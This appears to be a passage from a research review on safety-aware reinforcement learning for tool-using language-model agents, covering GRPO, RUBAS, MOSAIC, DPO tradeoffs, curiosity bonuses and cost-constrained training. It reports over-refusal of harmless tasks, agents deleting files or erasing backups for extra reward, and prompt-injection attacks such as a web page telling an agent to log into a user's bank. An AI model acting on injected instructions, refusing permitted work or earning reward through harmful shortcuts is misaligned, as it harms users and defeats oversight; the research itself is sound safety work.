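Suppose an agent tries four times to free up disk space and scores 1, 1, 1 and −1. GRPO gives the first three trajectories an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth −1.73. If the fourth ran nine harmless commands before deleting the wrong folder, the update makes all ten commands less likely. Over many groups the harmless commands should recover, because they also appear in successful runs, but this takes more data. With a cost for each step, the agent would learn directly that the deletion was the problem. GRPO also has no critic that could predict the deletion, as in the corridor example.

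### Four scores for one trajectory

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, make the end score more informative by splitting it into four parts: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness. For each training task, the language model GPT-5.1 writes a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Programs check almost all the criteria, and a judge model decides only whether a response is a refusal. Each part gets a score rᵢ from −1 to 1, and the reward is their weighted average,

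R(τ) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ.

Safety is therefore part of the reward, with no cost budget. With equal weights, a trajectory that completes its task with an unsafe choice of tools might score −1, 1, 1 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. A safe but unhelpful refusal might score 1, 1, 1 and −1, for the same reward. Loye and colleagues vary the weights by type of task and give a whole part of the reward a penalty score if the agent breaks a non-negotiable rule. These measures make such ties less likely, but good scores in other parts can still offset an unsafe action.

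They trained three models with GRPO on 2,353 synthetic tasks, with eight trajectories per task. Harmful requests made up 85 percent of the tasks. In the table, average risk is the mean of four safety benchmarks, where lower is safer. The tool-use score measures ordinary competence. The simple rule rewards outcomes such as refusing a harmful request without calling a tool.

| Model | Risk, untrained | Risk, simple rule | Risk, RUBAS | Tool use, untrained | Tool use, RUBAS |
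|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 24.2 | 15.9 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | Model collapsed | 28.2 | 68.4 | 71.0 |

RUBAS clearly beat the simple rule on the smallest model, but only narrowly on Qwen3-14B. Training GLM-4.7-Flash on the rule left it unable to use tools at all. Qwen3-14B was highly vulnerable to malicious instructions in the prompt, with 78% of these attacks succeeding. Its average risk was only 24.8 because its other three scores were 21, 0 and 0.

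Removing each of the reward's four parts in turn had different effects. On Qwen3-8B, safety fell by 12.0 points without the score for the final response and by 5.7 without the score for choosing tools. Without the score for tool inputs, safety rose by 6.2 points and tool use fell by 3.8, so that score seems to have helped competence more than safety.

### Refusing early or stopping late

Two trajectories can have the same outcome despite very different behaviour. Suppose a web page contains an instruction for an agent to log in to the user's bank. One agent refuses at once, while another opens the login page and starts to fill in the form before stopping. No money moves in either case, so both agents would get the same score if it were based on the outcome. If each unsafe step added 1 to the safety cost, the first agent's total would be 0 and the second's would be 2.

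Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, recover some of this difference without scoring individual steps. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan, may write an explicit safety check, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool that ends the run. Training uses GRPO with four trajectories per task. A judge model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each trajectory's main reward is its number of wins, so safety is again part of the reward. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise long outputs.

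Counting wins also helps when all four trajectories are unsafe. If an absolute score gave each of them −1, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from them. With three, two, one and no wins, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the agent moves towards the least harmful trajectory. But four safe trajectories could receive the same rewards, so win counts can't show whether an agent is within a cost budget.

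On Qwen2.5-7B, MOSAIC cut the harm score on a benchmark of malicious requests from 0.18 to 0.09 and raised refusals of those requests from 74 to 87 percent. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a separate score for each trajectory, the harm score was 0.14 and refusals were 79 percent. These smaller improvements support their claim that single scores don't capture differences in timing, although the benchmark doesn't directly measure how early the agent refused.

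Training made another model, Phi-4, less overcautious but also less safe. Its refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43 to 19 percent, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and the success rate of malicious instructions in the prompt rose from 19 to 28 percent. A constraint on harm could have limited the loss of safety.

### Does one combined score find the best behaviour?

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) scored safety and helpfulness separately on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model imitates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky, such as deleting files to free up space. Plaut trained four models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from recorded pairs of better and worse trajectories and so involves no new exploration.

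Across all training methods, safer models were less helpful, and a linear fit accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Training on the average of the safety and helpfulness scores only produced another model near that line. The recorded data did include trajectories that scored well on both, such as those in which the agent gathered information and then offered the user a choice. Training order also mattered. When safety training came first, 84 percent of its gain remained after helpfulness training.

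The training method may partly explain this tradeoff. When Loye and colleagues used their rubric scores to select pairs for DPO, Qwen3-8B's average risk fell only to 37.6 and its tool-use score dropped to 60.7, both much worse than with GRPO. They suggest that fixed pairs stop matching the model's behaviour as the model changes during training.

All three studies of tool use trained models on simulated tools or recorded runs and report safety results for the trained models. These results provide little evidence about how safely such an agent would learn with real tools.

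### Curiosity without a cost

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so it stalls if the model keeps producing the same kind of answer. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, address this with a curiosity bonus. They first tried counting similar responses, but most responses fell into the same few categories. Their bonus instead measures how unlikely the model found its own words:

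B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | earlier text),

where oₜ is the t-th of T words or word fragments. The agent receives

r + ω min( |r|/κ, αB ),

where r is the task's reward, ω and α are weights, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of that reward. A second version uses disagreement among several critics. The method raised scores on a mathematics competition, AIME, by about three points.

Neither version includes a safety cost, which hardly matters for mathematics problems but would matter for an agent with tools. Suppose r = 1 for freeing disk space, ω = α = 1 and κ = 3. The agent earns 1.1 for a familiar cleanup command with B = 0.1, and 1.3 for an unusual command with B = 0.3 that also erases the backups. The cap keeps the curiosity bonus smaller than the task reward, but the agent can still earn more by completing the task in a harmful way.

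### Agents trained under a cost limit

Girgis and colleagues combined GRPO with Lagrange multipliers. A trajectory's cost is 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the limit is an allowed rate of violations. Their method standardises reward and cost separately within the group before combining them. Subtracting the weighted cost from the reward first would make the standard deviation depend on the multipliers, so changing one multiplier would alter the effective weight of everything else. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, their method kept to its limits better than standardising after the subtraction, and performed as well or better.

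*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a language model acting as a family doctor. The agent questions and examines a simulated patient, orders tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. There are separate limits on safety failures (missed or unnecessary referrals) and on the cost of diagnosis. Spending on tests accumulates during the run, but a referral error appears only at the end.

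| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO with penalties | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with constraints | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The constrained agent did better than the penalised one on every measure, but it still missed 165 of the 201 referrals in the test set, only three fewer than the penalised agent. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. Once the multiplier reaches its cap, it acts like a fixed penalty, however far the agent is over the limit.

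The group comparison may also have limited the agent's learning. If each trajectory independently has an 89.6 percent chance of missing a referral, all eight in a group will miss it about 42 percent of the time. The cost of the miss is then the same for all eight and disappears when the group average is subtracted, so even a very large multiplier can't teach the agent to refer that patient.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar cost budget and multiplier to models that control robots from images and instructions, and trains them in a learned simulation. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within budgets that can change between requests.
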